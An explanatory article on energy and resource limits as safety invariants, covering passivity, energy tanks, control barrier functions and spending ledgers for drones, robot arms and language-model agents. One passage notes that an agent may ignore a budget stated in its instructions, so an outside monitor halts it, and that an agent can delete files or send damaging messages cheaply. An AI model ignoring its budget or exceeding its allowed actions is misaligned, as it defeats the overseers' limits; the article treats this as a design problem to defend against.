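# Energy and Resource Limits as Safety Invariants for Autonomous Systems

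## What is preserved and why it serves as a safety rule

An energy or resource limit is a safety rule that keeps one measurable quantity of an autonomous system above or below a set value while the system runs. Engineers apply such limits to robot arms that share a bench with people, to drones and spacecraft that have only the charge or fuel they carry, and to software agents that use a language model to take actions and buy services for a user. The designers want the limit to be an *invariant*, a statement about the system that is true at the start and stays true whatever the system does. Many of these rules are modeled on the conservation laws of physics, and sometimes named after them, but the resemblance is useful only in part.

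### States and invariants

An invariant is a statement about a system's *state*, the numbers that describe its condition at one moment. For a drone, these might be position, speed and remaining charge. A textbook from MIT OpenCourseWare (2015) gives a simpler example, a robot on a grid that can move only diagonally. If it starts at (0, 0), each step changes both coordinates by one, so their sum changes by two or not at all and always stays even. The robot can therefore never reach (1, 0), whose sum is odd, and we can know this without tracing its routes. *State Machines* (Meyer, 2013) gives the general principle that if a statement is true in the start state and every possible step preserves it, it is true in every state the system can reach. The proof must cover every possible step, and this one leaves out the possibility that someone picks the robot up and puts it down one square over.

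A safety invariant can include only states from which the controls can keep satisfying the safety rule forever. This set is smaller than the set of states that satisfy the rule now. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a car that is two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no brake can stop it in time.

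### From an exact law to an inequality

*Conservation Laws* (Nave) defines *energy* as the capacity for doing work. Its several forms can all be measured in joules. Lifting a 100-gram apple by a metre takes about one joule. A moving body has kinetic energy equal to half its mass times the square of its speed, and a raised body has potential energy equal to its weight times its height. *Power* is the rate at which energy flows, measured in joules per second, or watts.

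Under a *conservation law*, the total amount of some quantity, such as the energy of an isolated system, stays constant. The chapter *Conservation of Energy* in The Feynman Lectures on Physics explains this with a boy who owns 28 indestructible blocks, which his mother counts every evening. One day she finds only 26, because two have gone out an open window. Another day she finds 30, because a visiting friend left some of his own. The boy's blocks still number 28 on both days, but to get that total his mother has to add the blocks that left the house and subtract the ones that were brought in.

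An isolated system is one that exchanges nothing with the rest of the world, and Nave adds that as far as anyone knows there are none: nothing shields against gravity, and the electromagnetic force has infinite range. For a working robot this is more than a technicality. A weight that bounces on a frictionless spring keeps its total energy, as Folkertsma and Stramigioli (2017), in *Energy in Robotics*, show, but a robot always interacts with something. Its motors push energy in, friction turns energy into heat, and whatever it touches can add energy or take it away. What remains true is the account:

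energy stored now = energy stored at the start + energy that came in − energy that went out

Folkertsma and Stramigioli write the same account in terms of rates, where stored energy changes at a rate equal to the power supplied from outside minus the power lost to friction. Califano, Zanella and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of control barrier functions on energy transfers*, call this balance a statement of energy conservation because it shows every way energy can move. Since friction can only remove energy, dropping the friction term leaves an inequality in which the stored energy never exceeds the initial stored energy plus the energy supplied from outside. Control engineers call this property passivity.

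Safety comes from choosing one term of the energy account and putting a bound on it. The balance and the inequality alone don't make a machine safe, since a runaway lorry obeys both. Suppose a robot starts at rest on the floor, its motors are its only source of energy, and a cut-off stops them once they have supplied 50 joules. The robot then cannot hold more than 50 joules. Unlike the conservation law, this bound can be broken by any machine with a strong enough motor, so something has to enforce it.

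### One drone with three rules

One example is a 2-kilogram, battery-powered drone that flies at 10 metres per second and may spend up to 5 dollars on paid map queries.

A 2-kilogram drone flying at 10 metres per second has a kinetic energy of ½ × 2 × 10² = 100 joules, about enough to lift it five metres. An *energy ceiling* is a rule that the energy a machine holds or can release stays below a set value. Under a ceiling of 80 joules, this drone would have to fly slower than about 8.9 metres per second. The *Annex to Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945* from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, requires a class C1 drone either to transmit less than 80 joules to a human head when it strikes at terminal velocity or to weigh less than 900 grams. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019), one reason operators should register is that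 their drone can transfer more than 80 joules to a person in an impact. These limits are not directly comparable with the 100 joules of kinetic energy in flight, because a drone seldom transfers all its energy to a person it hits. The energy also changes form during a fall. The same drone hovering at 30 metres has no kinetic energy, but it has nearly 590 joules of potential energy to lose on the way down. A ceiling therefore has to specify which energy it covers and at which moment.

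A *reserve floor* is a rule that a stored resource never falls below what the machine needs to reach a place of safety or resupply. Suppose the drone draws 200 watts and is 600 metres from home. In still air the flight back takes 60 seconds and 12,000 joules, but a headwind of 5 metres per second doubles both. Because the floor changes with distance and wind, a fixed battery percentage is a crude substitute for it. As with the car and the wall, a drone with a little charge left satisfies "the battery is not empty" but may already have no way home. Hobbs and colleagues describe a spacecraft whose fuel is one of the five numbers in its state and must never drop below zero. That spacecraft can drift around its target on certain closed orbits without any thrust, so its reserve floor is the fuel it needs to get onto one of them. EASA's class C1 requirement is weaker than a reserve floor because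 it calls only for a clear low-battery warning that leaves the remote pilot time to land, and relies on the pilot to do so.

A *spending ledger* is an account of a fixed budget in which the shares handed out may never add up to more than the whole. Suppose the drone's planning software has 5 dollars. It starts two sub-agents, which are helper programs for parts of the job, gives each of them 2 dollars, and keeps 1 dollar for itself. It cannot then start another helper with 1.50. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026), which also uses 5 dollars as an example of a cost budget, calls this requirement a conservation law: the total consumption of all the agents cannot exceed the budget of the system. However, the requirement is an inequality that no physical law enforces, so a software bug can hand out the same dollar twice, which cannot happen with a joule.

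| | Energy ceiling | Reserve floor | Spending ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity on the drone | Energy of motion | Battery charge | Money for map queries |
| What comes in | Work by the motors, gusts, loss of height | Charging on the ground | The owner's 5 dollars |
| What goes out | Air drag, braking, impact | Motors and electronics | Paid queries |
| The rule | Stay below a set value | Keep at least the cost of the trip home | Shares total no more than 5 dollars |

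### Why engineers choose such quantities

A robot arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven speeds, and setting a separate limit on each would be tedious and error-prone. The arm's mechanical energy is a single number that depends on all fourteen. In *Energy budgets for coordinate invariant robot control in physical human–robot interaction*, Lachner, Allmendinger and colleagues (2021) gave a robot an energy budget from which the controller tuned its own settings, which reduced the safety-related parameters to one energy value. They think this could make it much quicker to set up a robot for work near people.

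They also object that the usual limits on velocity or predicted force depend strongly on the choice of coordinates. One engineer may describe an arm by its joint angles and another by the position of its hand. They will write down different numbers for the same motion, but they will agree on the energy. Kinetic energy still depends on the observer's motion, however. The drone carries 100 joules relative to a person who stands still and 225 joules relative to a cyclist who rides towards it at 5 metres per second. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) therefore use the relative speed at impact in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, a review of the safety limits for robots that touch people.

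Totals also add across parts. When Folkertsma and Stramigioli connect two systems, the energy of the whole is the sum of the two energies, so a bound on each part gives a bound on the whole without a new analysis. Joint speeds lack this property because the sum of two joint speeds has no general meaning. Addition also lets a ledger work across a chain of delegation. If each agent's own spending plus what it hands out never exceeds what it received, total spending stays within the top-level budget, however many layers of sub-agents there are.

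For machines that run on learned software, the most important reason is probably that the rule can work without anyone understanding the software. A *safety filter* sits between the controller and the machine and changes commands as little as possible to keep a safety rule true. If the rule allows 9 metres per second, the filter reduces a command of 12 to 9 and leaves a command of 6 unchanged. Engineers can compute the altered command in several ways, including with barrier functions. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the filter's design does not depend on the controller. Engineers therefore do not have to verify safety again each time the controller changes, and verification gets no harder as the controller grows more complex.

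Folkertsma and Stramigioli demonstrated this with a motor, a pulley and a mass of 1 kilogram. They commanded a constant torque strong enough to lift the mass, with no instruction to stop. A counter gave the motor a budget of 5 joules and, once the motor had used it up, blocked any action that would add more energy. Five joules can lift the mass about half a metre, but it stopped slightly lower because friction in the gearbox had taken some of the energy. When someone pulled the mass down by hand, the counter credited the energy that flowed back, and the motor lifted the mass again until the budget ran out. The counter contained no model of the mass or of the control program. Ye and Tan similarly place their monitor outside the agent, because an agent that only reads its remaining budget in its instructions may ignore it. The monitor checks consumption after each action and halts the agent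 at the limit.

### What every such rule depends on

All of these rules require that someone can measure the quantity, that the designers know its inflows and outflows, and that the quantity tracks the harm they want to prevent. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other two hold.

Folkertsma and Stramigioli calculate the energy an electric motor supplies between two readings by multiplying a constant of the motor by the current and the change in position. The result is exact however far apart the readings are, provided that the current stays constant between them and the position sensor is at the motor. With a coarse sensor, they get an upper and a lower bound instead, and the gap between the bounds widens over time. Spending by software agents is harder to measure in one respect. Providers of language models charge by the token, a short piece of text, and Ye and Tan note that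 the number of tokens a call has used is available only when the call ends. A single expensive call can therefore go over the budget before their ledger can stop the next one.

*Unmodelled power* is energy per second that enters or leaves a system and that its controller does not account for. For example, a gust that raises the drone's speed from 10 to 12 metres per second adds 44 joules. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) describes a simple case in which a robot already holds all the energy its bound allows and someone pushes it in the direction it is moving. The push can take the robot over the limit even though the controller has supplied no extra energy. The paper's remedy is to count the outside energy as well, which works only to the extent that the robot can detect it.

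The direction of an energy accounting error determines which limit it threatens. An unnoticed loss leaves a machine with less energy than calculated. This is harmless under an energy ceiling, as with the friction in the gearbox, but dangerous when the machine must keep a minimum reserve. For example, a headwind missing from the drone's calculations can leave it stranded even though it stays well below its energy ceiling. An unnoticed gain doesn't threaten the reserve, but it can push the machine over its ceiling.

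The link between energy and harm is the part of the case for energy limits most open to dispute. Folkertsma and Stramigioli justify energy budgets on the grounds that damage and injury correlate strongly with energy transfer. Zanella and colleagues, who include Stramigioli, are more guarded, observing that the same energy causes sharp pain through a needle and little or none through a foam ball. The rate of delivery matters too. Spread over ten seconds, 100 joules is a gentle 10 watts, but delivered in a hundredth of a second it is 10,000 watts. EASA's drone rules deal with sharp edges and propellers separately from the 80-joule limit, which seems right. The link to harm is weaker still for the spending ledger, because a 5-dollar budget limits the bill but an agent can delete a file or send a damaging message for almost nothing.

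Different kinds of evidence bear on these conditions, and one kind cannot replace another. A proof can cover every command a controller might issue, which no test can do, but it applies only to a model of the system. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantees are invalid when the real system departs significantly from the model. The Feynman Lectures on Physics likewise derives the law for lifting machines by argument alone, then cautions that the reasoning might be wrong and that only experiment can settle it.

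Researchers have measured how much energy or force causes pain in people. Zanella and colleagues trace the current limits for robots largely to a University of Mainz study, which recorded the onset of pain in 100 healthy adults across 29 regions of the body under slow, steady pressure. Researchers cannot continue such tests to the point of injury, so figures for serious injury come from cadavers, crash-test dummies and accident reconstructions. This leaves mild injury in living people largely undocumented.

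Robot experiments involve real motors, sensors and delays, but only under conditions the experimenters thought to set up. Records of deployed machines include unplanned weather and mishaps, but they are hard to interpret because a drone may have returned safely due to its reserve rule, a careful pilot or luck. Tests on software agents are easy to repeat, although their results may not apply to the next model. An incident with such an agent proves that a failure can happen but gives little idea of how often it does.

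## Proofs that a controller adds only a bounded amount of energy

Engineers can prove that a robot and its controller together form a passive system, even if the controller is a neural network whose commands nobody can predict. They often use an *energy tank*, a number stored in the controller that tracks how much more energy it may put into the robot. The proof is short and, within its assumptions, sound. Researchers disagree about how much safety it provides, and some of the sharpest criticism comes from people who helped invent the method.

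### From the power balance to the inequality

Consider a mass m that slides along a floor at speed v. A motor pushes it with force F, and friction pulls back with force b·v, where b is a constant. Newton's second law gives m times the acceleration = F − b·v. Multiplying both sides by v turns the forces into powers:

rate of change of ½mv² = F·v − b·v²

The motor supplies F·v and friction removes b·v², which can never be negative because it contains a square. Summing over time and dropping the friction term gives the passivity inequality:

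energy stored now − energy stored at the start ≤ energy supplied since the start

Folkertsma and Stramigioli simulate such a mass with m = 1 kilogram, b = 0.5 newton-seconds per metre and a push of 0.5 newtons. It settles at 1 metre per second, where the motor supplies half a watt and friction removes half a watt. Every minute after that, the motor supplies another 30 joules, yet the mass still holds only half a joule. Califano, Rashad and colleagues (2022), in *On the use of energy tanks for robotic systems*, call the dissipated energy a passivity margin because it measures by how much the inequality holds.

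The derivation for an arm with several joints has the same form. The supplied power is the sum of each joint's torque times its speed, and the centrifugal and Coriolis terms drop out because they only move energy between joints. A *port-Hamiltonian* model makes this bookkeeping explicit for any physical system:

dx/dt = [J(x) − R(x)] ∂H/∂x + g(x)u  and  y = g(x)ᵀ ∂H/∂x

Here x is the state, H is the total energy, u is an input such as a force, and y is the matching output, such as a velocity, so that yᵀu is a power. The matrix J describes how energy moves around inside the system. Its entries mirror each other across the diagonal with opposite signs, which means that whatever one part gains another part loses. The matrix R describes the losses, and g describes how the input acts on the state. Working out the rate of change of H leaves only two terms:

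dH/dt = yᵀu − (∂H/∂x)ᵀ R(x) (∂H/∂x)

This is again the supplied power minus the lost power. Engineers call the pair (u, y) a power port. A robot has one port where its motors act and another where the outside world touches it. Zanella, Palli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics*, state that passivity-based control aims to ensure that the robot and its controller, taken together, gain energy only through the port to the outside world.

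Controllers can easily break this condition. Under *impedance control*, an arm behaves as if a spring and a damper connected its hand to a target point. *Passive Variable Impedance For Shared Control* (Mühlbauer, Werner and colleagues, 2026) shows that a controller can violate passivity by stiffening the virtual spring while it is stretched. A spring with a stiffness of 300 newtons per metre, stretched by 10 centimetres, holds 1.5 joules. If the controller raises the stiffness to 1,000 newtons per metre, the spring holds 5 joules, and the controller has added the extra 3.5. Moving the target point can also inject energy, as Folkertsma and Stramigioli note. A controller that is passive in theory can also lose this property when it runs on a computer. *Safety and Guaranteed Stability Through Embedded Energy-Aware Actuators* attributes this to computing and communication delays, and proposes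 actuators that themselves meter the energy they inject, so that the guarantee holds even if communication is lost completely.

### Contact with an unknown environment

When a passive robot leans on a sprung door, the energy that leaves the robot at the point of contact enters the door. Adding the two passivity inequalities cancels this exchanged energy, so the total stored in both can never exceed the initial total unless an outside source adds energy. If the robot starts with 3 joules and the door with 2, the pair never holds more than 5 without such a source. The pair is stable in the sense that its energy stays bounded, but it also needs friction to come to rest. Hogan shows in *Interaction Stability*, a set of MIT lecture notes, that an isolated system whose every motion dissipates energy keeps losing it until it reaches equilibrium.

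Roboticists like the argument because it doesn't depend on the door's weight, stiffness or shape. *Control Barrier Functions for Singularity Avoidance in Passivity-Based Manipulator Control* (2021) points out that under other notions of stability for nonlinear systems, two machines that are each stable alone may be unstable when joined.

Folkertsma and Stramigioli also prove the converse: for any robot that is not passive, some passive partner makes the pair unstable. They reason that some sequence of pushes can draw unlimited energy out of such a robot. A device that stores energy without loss could deliver exactly that sequence by continually changing its gearing, provided it starts with enough energy for any early pushes that put more energy into the robot than they draw out. The device creates no energy, so it is passive, but its stored energy grows without limit once it is connected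 to the robot. Folkertsma and Stramigioli conclude that a robot that may touch unknown things must be passive, a position known in the field as "passivity as must". They concede in a footnote that the device might never occur in practice.

Khong and van der Schaft (2017), in *Converse passivity theorems*, give a version with more exact conditions. They credit Colgate and Hogan (1988) with the original result, for linear systems with one input and one output, and extend it to nonlinear systems. The robot must be bounded, meaning its response is never more than a fixed multiple of what drives it, and time-invariant, meaning it responds to the same push in the same way whenever the push comes. A controller that follows a timetable fails the second condition. If a robot meets both conditions, its motion stays within a fixed multiple of the outside push, whatever passive object it touches, if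 and only if it is *output strictly passive*. In practice, this requires some damping of every motion at the point of contact. A frictionless mass is passive but not output strictly passive, because a rhythmic push can make it swing ever wider once it is attached to a spring. *The converse of the passivity and small-gain theorems for input-output maps* (2017) extends the result to systems described by their internal state, the usual way to model a robot.

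Not everyone accepts that passivity is necessary. *Robot Impedance Control and Passivity Analysis with Inner Torque and Velocity Feedback* (2014) describes it as necessary and sufficient for linear time-invariant systems but only sufficient for nonlinear ones. The 2017 theorems weaken that objection but don't remove it, because they hold only under certain conditions. *Series Elastic Force Control for Soft Robotic Fluid Actuators* (2020) treats passivity as a conservative requirement that engineers may break if they test carefully over all potential contact conditions. One candidate for such an exception is the ordinary force controller that keeps adjusting its push until the error disappears, which is passive only if its gain is very low or the machine has heavy damping.

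Much of this dispute seems to be about the word "any". The theorem guarantees that for every non-passive robot there is some passive object that makes it unstable on contact, but it doesn't establish whether a table top or a door handle is such an object. The case for passivity is much stronger for a household robot than for a sanding machine, because only the sanding machine's designers can list what it will touch and test each item.

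### How an energy tank works

The counter that limited Folkertsma and Stramigioli's lifting motor to 5 joules was a simple energy tank. The designer or a supervising program chooses how much energy the tank starts with. A standard tank has a single state z and contains T = ½z². The tank is only a record in software, and the physical energy comes from the battery or the wall socket.

A lossless link then connects the tank to the robot. When the controller requests a force w while the robot moves at speed v, the link delivers w and changes the tank's energy at the rate −w·v. The tank therefore drains when the force acts along the motion and fills when the force acts against it. The link multiplies the tank's state z by w/z to get the force, and multiplies v by −w/z to get the rate of change of z. Because these factors are equal and opposite, the power leaving the tank equals the power entering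 the robot. However the controller chooses w, the total energy of the robot and tank can rise only through work from outside, which is the passivity inequality with the tank counted as part of the stored energy.

The factor w/z is undefined when z is zero, so the designer sets a small threshold above zero. In the version that Califano and colleagues describe, when z is below this threshold, the controller's command drops to zero unless the command would take energy out of the robot. The proof fails without this disconnection rule.

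Many designs also refill the tank with energy that friction and damping have removed from the robot, since this loss leaves slack in the inequality. *Compliant Non-Prehensile Pushing Manipulation* (Cufino, Selvaggio and colleagues, 2026) does this for an arm that pushes a rack of test tubes across a table. With refilling, the energy the robot holds at any moment stays bounded, but the controller's total output over a day does not, because the controller can replace each joule that friction removes. The amount refilled also has to be accurate. The controller computes its own damping but can only estimate the friction in a bearing. If the estimate is too high, the tank gains energy that the robot never lost, and the guarantee no longer holds.

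A cap stops the tank from accumulating a lot of energy during a long quiet period. On their ABB robot, Cufino and colleagues started the tank at 5 mJ, capped it at 6 mJ and disconnected it when it fell to 1.5 mJ. They chose these values by trial, so that the tank would not interfere with ordinary pushing but would empty quickly when someone blocked the rack.

Valves limit how fast energy can leave the tank. If the limit is 10 watts and a command would draw 40, the valve scales the command down to a quarter. A valve can also make the disconnection gradual instead of sudden. *Interactive Force-Impedance Control* (2025) divides the tank into two chambers, one for the energy a force task needs and one for the energy that contact brings in, and fades out the force control as either chamber runs low.

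The proof covers only energy that flows through a tank. *ATP* (2026), a controller for an arm exoskeleton, uses one tank for its torque controller and another for its observer, the program that estimates what the sensors do not measure. *Interaction Dynamics MPC for Knee Rehabilitation Exoskeletons* (2026) uses a tank only for the corrective part of the torque. The paper states that the result is "not a passivity certificate" for the robot and the wearer, because the tank does not account for the model-based torque, the inner motor loop or the communication delay. The test-tube system has a less obvious gap, because a sensor at the wrist cannot separate the force on the rack from the force of a person's hand. Cufino and colleagues therefore calculate the energy drawn from the tank using the force their controller predicts, so their guarantee depends on the accuracy of that prediction.

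### One joule and a hundred joules

Califano and colleagues work through an example in which a constant force of 1 newton pushes a 1-kilogram mass from rest without friction. The tank starts with 1 joule. After t seconds, the mass moves at t metres per second and has gained ½t² joules, leaving 1 − ½t² joules in the tank. The tank empties after about 1.41 seconds, when the mass has travelled 1 metre and is moving at about 1.41 metres per second. Disconnection then removes the force, but the mass keeps moving at that speed.

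The disconnection rule is still needed when T = ½z² is replaced with an exponential function, which never equals zero. Some designers had made this change hoping to avoid the rule, but the energy drains at the same rate whichever function records it. In the example, z in the exponential tank goes to minus infinity at the same 1.41 seconds, and the calculation breaks down there.

With 100 joules in the tank, the same push can continue for 14.1 seconds and bring the mass to 14.1 metres per second, about 51 kilometres per hour. A force of 100 newtons would bring it to that speed in about a seventh of a second, over a distance of one metre. The proof holds in both cases because the theorem requires only that the initial energy in the tank be finite.

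### The objections and the replies

Cristian Secchi and Stefano Stramigioli wrote the paper with two colleagues, and both had also co-written the 2006 paper that first proposed the tank. The four reject the common claim that passivity is necessary for safety. Safety depends on the task, the machine and the hazard, and has no single mathematical definition. A full tank can also release its energy in a short burst, and refilling makes this more likely. They add that in some designs, engineers start with a passive controller, add a safety routine that destroys its passivity, and then use a tank to restore it. The tank's purpose is unclear if the routine already makes the robot safe.

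Their other complaints are practical. No general rule fixes how much energy to supply at the start or when to add more, so engineers decide case by case. Some tasks also need energy continually. A walking robot, for example, loses energy at every step, and a purely passive controller cannot replace it.

Limiting the power drawn from the tank prevents a sudden burst of energy. A 10-watt valve on the 100-joule tank, for example, would spread the release over at least ten seconds. Califano and colleagues cite valve designs that impose such limits, and a later version that learns suitable limits by repeating the task. However, the valve controls the flow of energy from the controller into the robot, while in a collision energy flows from the robot into whatever it hits. The mass could still reach 14 metres per second, though more slowly, and strike someone with all 100 joules.

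Task-based budgets address that problem more directly. The *task energy* is the smallest initial amount with which the robot can finish a task without emptying the tank. Zanella and colleagues propose measuring it by running the controller many times without a tank, then filling the tank only slightly above the highest consumption. An empty tank is then also a sign that the task is not going as usual. This seems the better of the two replies because it bases the energy bound in the proof on what the task needs. However, it depends on trial runs that resemble the real job, and a task that needs 100 joules still requires a tank with at least that much energy.

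Tasks such as walking usually rely on a supervisor that adds energy on a schedule, and Califano and colleagues accept that this gives up strict passivity. *Robust Semi-passive Velocity Field Control with Boundedness Guarantees for Safe Interaction* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the controller is provably passive while the robot's kinetic energy is above a threshold, and injects energy below it to keep the task going. A person who holds such a robot back slows it down, and may bring its kinetic energy below the threshold, where the passivity proof does not apply.

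Mühlbauer and colleagues do not use an energy tank. Their controller may stiffen its virtual spring only as fast as damping is removing energy at that moment, so no reserve builds up for later release. Califano and colleagues would keep the tank but use it mainly to measure energy and power, and they are willing to relax the passivity requirement when a task calls for it.

### Tanks around learned policies

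The proof does not depend on how the controller chooses its commands, so an engineer can put a tank around a policy that a robot has learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning). In simulation, Zanella and colleagues took an existing policy that opens a door with a seven-joint arm and measured its highest energy use over 100 runs. They then applied an outside force strong enough to exhaust a tank of that size. Without a tank, the policy's energy use kept rising. Adding one, which required no retraining, stopped it at the budget. The result confirms the limit that the proof had already established, but limiting the energy does not ensure that the robot opens the door.

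In another experiment, a policy learned to swing up a pendulum with the tank in place, and each attempt ended when the tank ran out. It learned more slowly than a policy without a tank but reached about the same score and used less energy. During training, the policy without a tank at times used almost 50 times as much energy. This difference matters most when training takes place on a real machine.

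Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2025) tested a real robot arm in *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks*. The arm had to find its way through a maze by touch, using a policy that chose both its movements and its stiffness. They trained some policies with no energy rule, some with an energy budget, and some with both a budget and a power limit. They left the energy tank out of training because a filter that corrects bad commands would mask the policy's violations. For deployment, they added a layer that enforced a budget of 6 joules and a power limit of 0.5 watts.

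In simulation, the policy trained without energy rules finished the maze every time when the energy limits weren't enforced. When the researchers ended any run that broke a limit, this policy consistently failed because it drew power too fast. With the layer in place, no policy broke an energy limit and success rates rose sharply. Part of that improvement is true by definition, because violations counted as failures and the layer makes them impossible. Policies trained with a budget also used less energy for the same task, which is a more informative result. But training with overly strict limits, an 8-joule budget and a 0.7-watt power limit, lowered average success to 62%, with very large differences between training runs.

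On the real arm, each policy had three trials with the layer switched on. The three policies trained with energy rules succeeded in every trial. The policy trained without them failed once, when it pressed too hard at a turn in the maze. Three trials per policy are too few to rank the policies, but the failure is a small example of Califano and colleagues' point, because the layer kept the robot passive while it applied excessive force.

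More recent work applies similar guarantees to other controllers whose commands are hard to foresee. Cufino and colleagues placed their energy tank after a predictive controller, which replans its forces many times a second. Mühlbauer and colleagues designed their method for stiffness that can change arbitrarily, including when a learned model sets it according to the model's own uncertainty.

### People, motors and wind

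The stability theorem assumes that whatever the robot touches is passive, as a table is. It does not cover active environments, such as a person using their muscles, a motor-driven conveyor belt, or wind carrying energy from elsewhere. Khong and van der Schaft say only that it is "not completely unreasonable" to assume a passive environment.

The passivity inequality still holds during contact with a person, but it guarantees little because nothing limits the energy the person supplies. Zanella and colleagues note that stability can survive if the robot's damping removes energy at least as fast as the person adds it. Someone who pushes with 50 newtons at half a metre per second supplies 25 watts. To absorb that at the same speed, the robot needs a damping of 100 newton-seconds per metre, which would make it feel sluggish to guide by hand. A harder push at that speed would need more damping.

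An outside push can also refill the tank, as happened in the lifting experiment when a hand pulled down the mass. Zanella and colleagues prevent this with a tank whose energy can only decrease, but some tasks then need more energy in the tank at the start.

Some harm has nothing to do with the robot's energy. In their later review of contact safety, Zanella and colleagues ask how a stationary robot can remain safe when a person runs into it. The person may be hurt even if the robot's energy tank is empty and the robot is as passive as a machine can be.

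### When the tank is empty

Researchers have chosen quite different responses to an empty tank:

| Design | Response to an empty tank |
|---|---|
| Califano and colleagues | Command drops to zero unless it would absorb energy |
| Zanella and colleagues | Joint torques drop to zero; in training, the attempt ends, which on a real robot would mean braking the joints |
| Zhang and colleagues | Stiffness can no longer rise |
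| Cufino and colleagues | The target stops moving ahead of the arm, so the push stops growing |
| *Interactive Force-Impedance Control* | Force control fades out, spring-like control stays on |
| *Interaction Dynamics MPC for Knee Rehabilitation Exoskeletons* | Corrective torque shrinks to fit the energy left |

For an arm bolted to a bench, most of these are harmless, and the main consequence is an unfinished task. The consequences are worse for a machine that someone wears. In a stress test with a depleted tank, the knee exoskeleton's filter intervened 2,441 times and the tank's energy never went below zero, but the typical tracking error rose to 0.37 radians, or about 21 degrees at the knee.

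For a machine that must stay aloft or upright, disconnection can itself cause an accident. Suppose a drone empties its energy tank while climbing. If the rule sets thrust to zero, the drone soon stops rising, and one second later it is falling at nearly 10 metres per second. The rule that Califano and colleagues describe still allows thrust against a fall, because that thrust absorbs energy. In theory this lets the drone stop its fall, but its rotors need time to respond, and it stays level only through constant small corrections, some of which add energy. A walking robot has a similar problem, since locking its joints in mid-stride would probably topple it.

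One solution, which Cufino and colleagues use for their robot arms, is to cancel the machine's weight separately and draw on the tank only for other motion. A drone built this way would hover when its tank ran out. But the tank would not account for work done against gravity, so a climb of 10 metres would add 196 joules of potential energy that a later motor failure could release. Like the runaway lorry, the drone would satisfy the passivity inequality throughout its fall.

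## Proofs that an energy ceiling or a battery reserve holds

An energy tank limits how much energy a controller can put into a robot, but it does not determine the robot's maximum speed or whether its battery will last. Engineers can prove limits on both by starting from the safety rule and working out which commands keep it true. Like the passivity proofs, these proofs cover any controller, as long as the motors, battery and charger behave as the model assumes.

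### A margin that may shrink only so fast

A set of states is *forward invariant* if a system that starts in it never leaves it. The diagonal robot's even sum illustrates the same idea, but a machine in continuous motion has no separate steps to check, so engineers have to check rates of change instead. They first write the rule as a *barrier function* h, which depends on the state and is non-negative exactly where the rule holds. For a ceiling of 80 joules, h is 80 minus the kinetic energy in joules, or the margin left.

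*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the central result to the 1940s, when Nagumo proved that, if the slope of h is nonzero on the boundary (where h = 0), the set is forward invariant if and only if h is not falling at any point there. This condition applies only at the boundary, so it gives a controller no guidance until the margin is gone. Some later methods required that h never fall anywhere, which is safe but far too strict, because a robot under that rule could slow down but never speed up again.

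The condition now in general use lies between these two:

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

Here α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0, and the simplest choice is α(h) = γh for some positive constant γ. The margin h may shrink no faster than α(h), so the maximum rate falls as the margin gets smaller. With γ = 1 per second, a margin of 44 joules may fall at up to 44 joules per second, and a margin of 16 joules at up to 16. A margin that always falls at the maximum rate follows the curve h(0)·e^(−γt), which approaches zero without reaching it. The actual margin can never be below that curve, so a margin that starts at 44 joules is still at least about 16 joules after one second and about 6 after two.

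h is a barrier function only if the machine also has a command that meets the condition in every state under consideration. Ames and colleagues show that any controller that always picks such commands, and changes them without sudden jumps, keeps the machine in the safe set. Conversely, they show that if the safe set is closed and bounded and some controller can keep the machine inside it, then h meets the condition for some α, so engineers lose nothing by using the condition. If noise or a modelling error pushes the machine outside the set, h becomes negative and the condition requires h to rise, which brings the machine back.

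### Changing a command as little as possible

A safety filter built on this condition solves a small optimisation problem many times a second:

minimise ‖u − u_requested‖² subject to: rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

In most robots the command u enters the equations of motion linearly, so the condition sets one straight boundary in the space of possible commands. The filter leaves commands on the permitted side unchanged and moves any other command to the nearest point on the boundary. If there is only one condition and the motors have no limits, a formula gives the filtered command directly. Otherwise engineers use a standard solver for this type of problem, which is called a quadratic program.

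If the 2-kilogram drone flies level with no air drag, a forward force F adds energy at the rate F·v. With an 80-joule ceiling and γ = 1 per second, the condition becomes F·v ≤ 80 − K, where K is the kinetic energy.

| Speed (m/s) | Kinetic energy (J) | Margin (J) | Largest forward force (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 64 | 16 |
| 6 | 36 | 44 | 7.3 |
| 8 | 64 | 16 | 2 |
| 8.9 | 79.2 | 0.8 | 0.09 |
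| 9 | 81 | −1 | −0.11 (must brake) |

If the navigation software requests 5 newtons, the filter passes all 5 at 6 metres per second but only 2 at 8 metres per second. A larger γ would let the drone accelerate hard until it was close to the ceiling, while a smaller one would restrain it earlier and more gently.

### Why the kinetic-energy filter only removes energy

Califano, Logmans and Roozing (2024), in *Limiting Kinetic Energy Through Control Barrier Functions*, apply the condition to a whole robot arm, with h = Kmax − K. They prove in four steps that the filter's own contribution never adds energy to the robot, whatever the controller commands.

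1. In the model, only the motors and gravity change the kinetic energy. Let P(u) be the power the motors supply under command u, and let G be the power that goes into lifting the arm, which is negative when the arm sinks. Then K changes at the rate P(u) − G, and h changes at the rate G − P(u).
2. The barrier condition is therefore G − P(u) ≥ −α(h), or P(u) ≤ α(h) + G. The right-hand side depends only on the state. Call it L.
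3. If the requested command supplies no more power than L, the filter leaves it alone and contributes nothing.
4. If the requested command supplies more than L, the filter has to replace it with one that supplies at most L. Because power is linear in the command, the power of the filter's correction is the new power minus the requested power, which is negative.

When the drone's software commands a force of 5 newtons at 8 metres per second, that force would supply 40 watts. The filter reduces it to 2 newtons, or 16 watts, by adding a 3-newton braking force that removes 24 watts.

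A passive controller therefore stays passive when an engineer adds this filter, even without an energy tank. The filter also addresses one of the complaints about tanks. With a kinetic-energy ceiling of 1 joule, the 1-kilogram mass that reached 14 metres per second on a full tank would reach at most about 1.4 metres per second, however long the push lasted. The engineer needs to know the arm's inertia and weight, but not its Coriolis forces, which drop out of the calculation.

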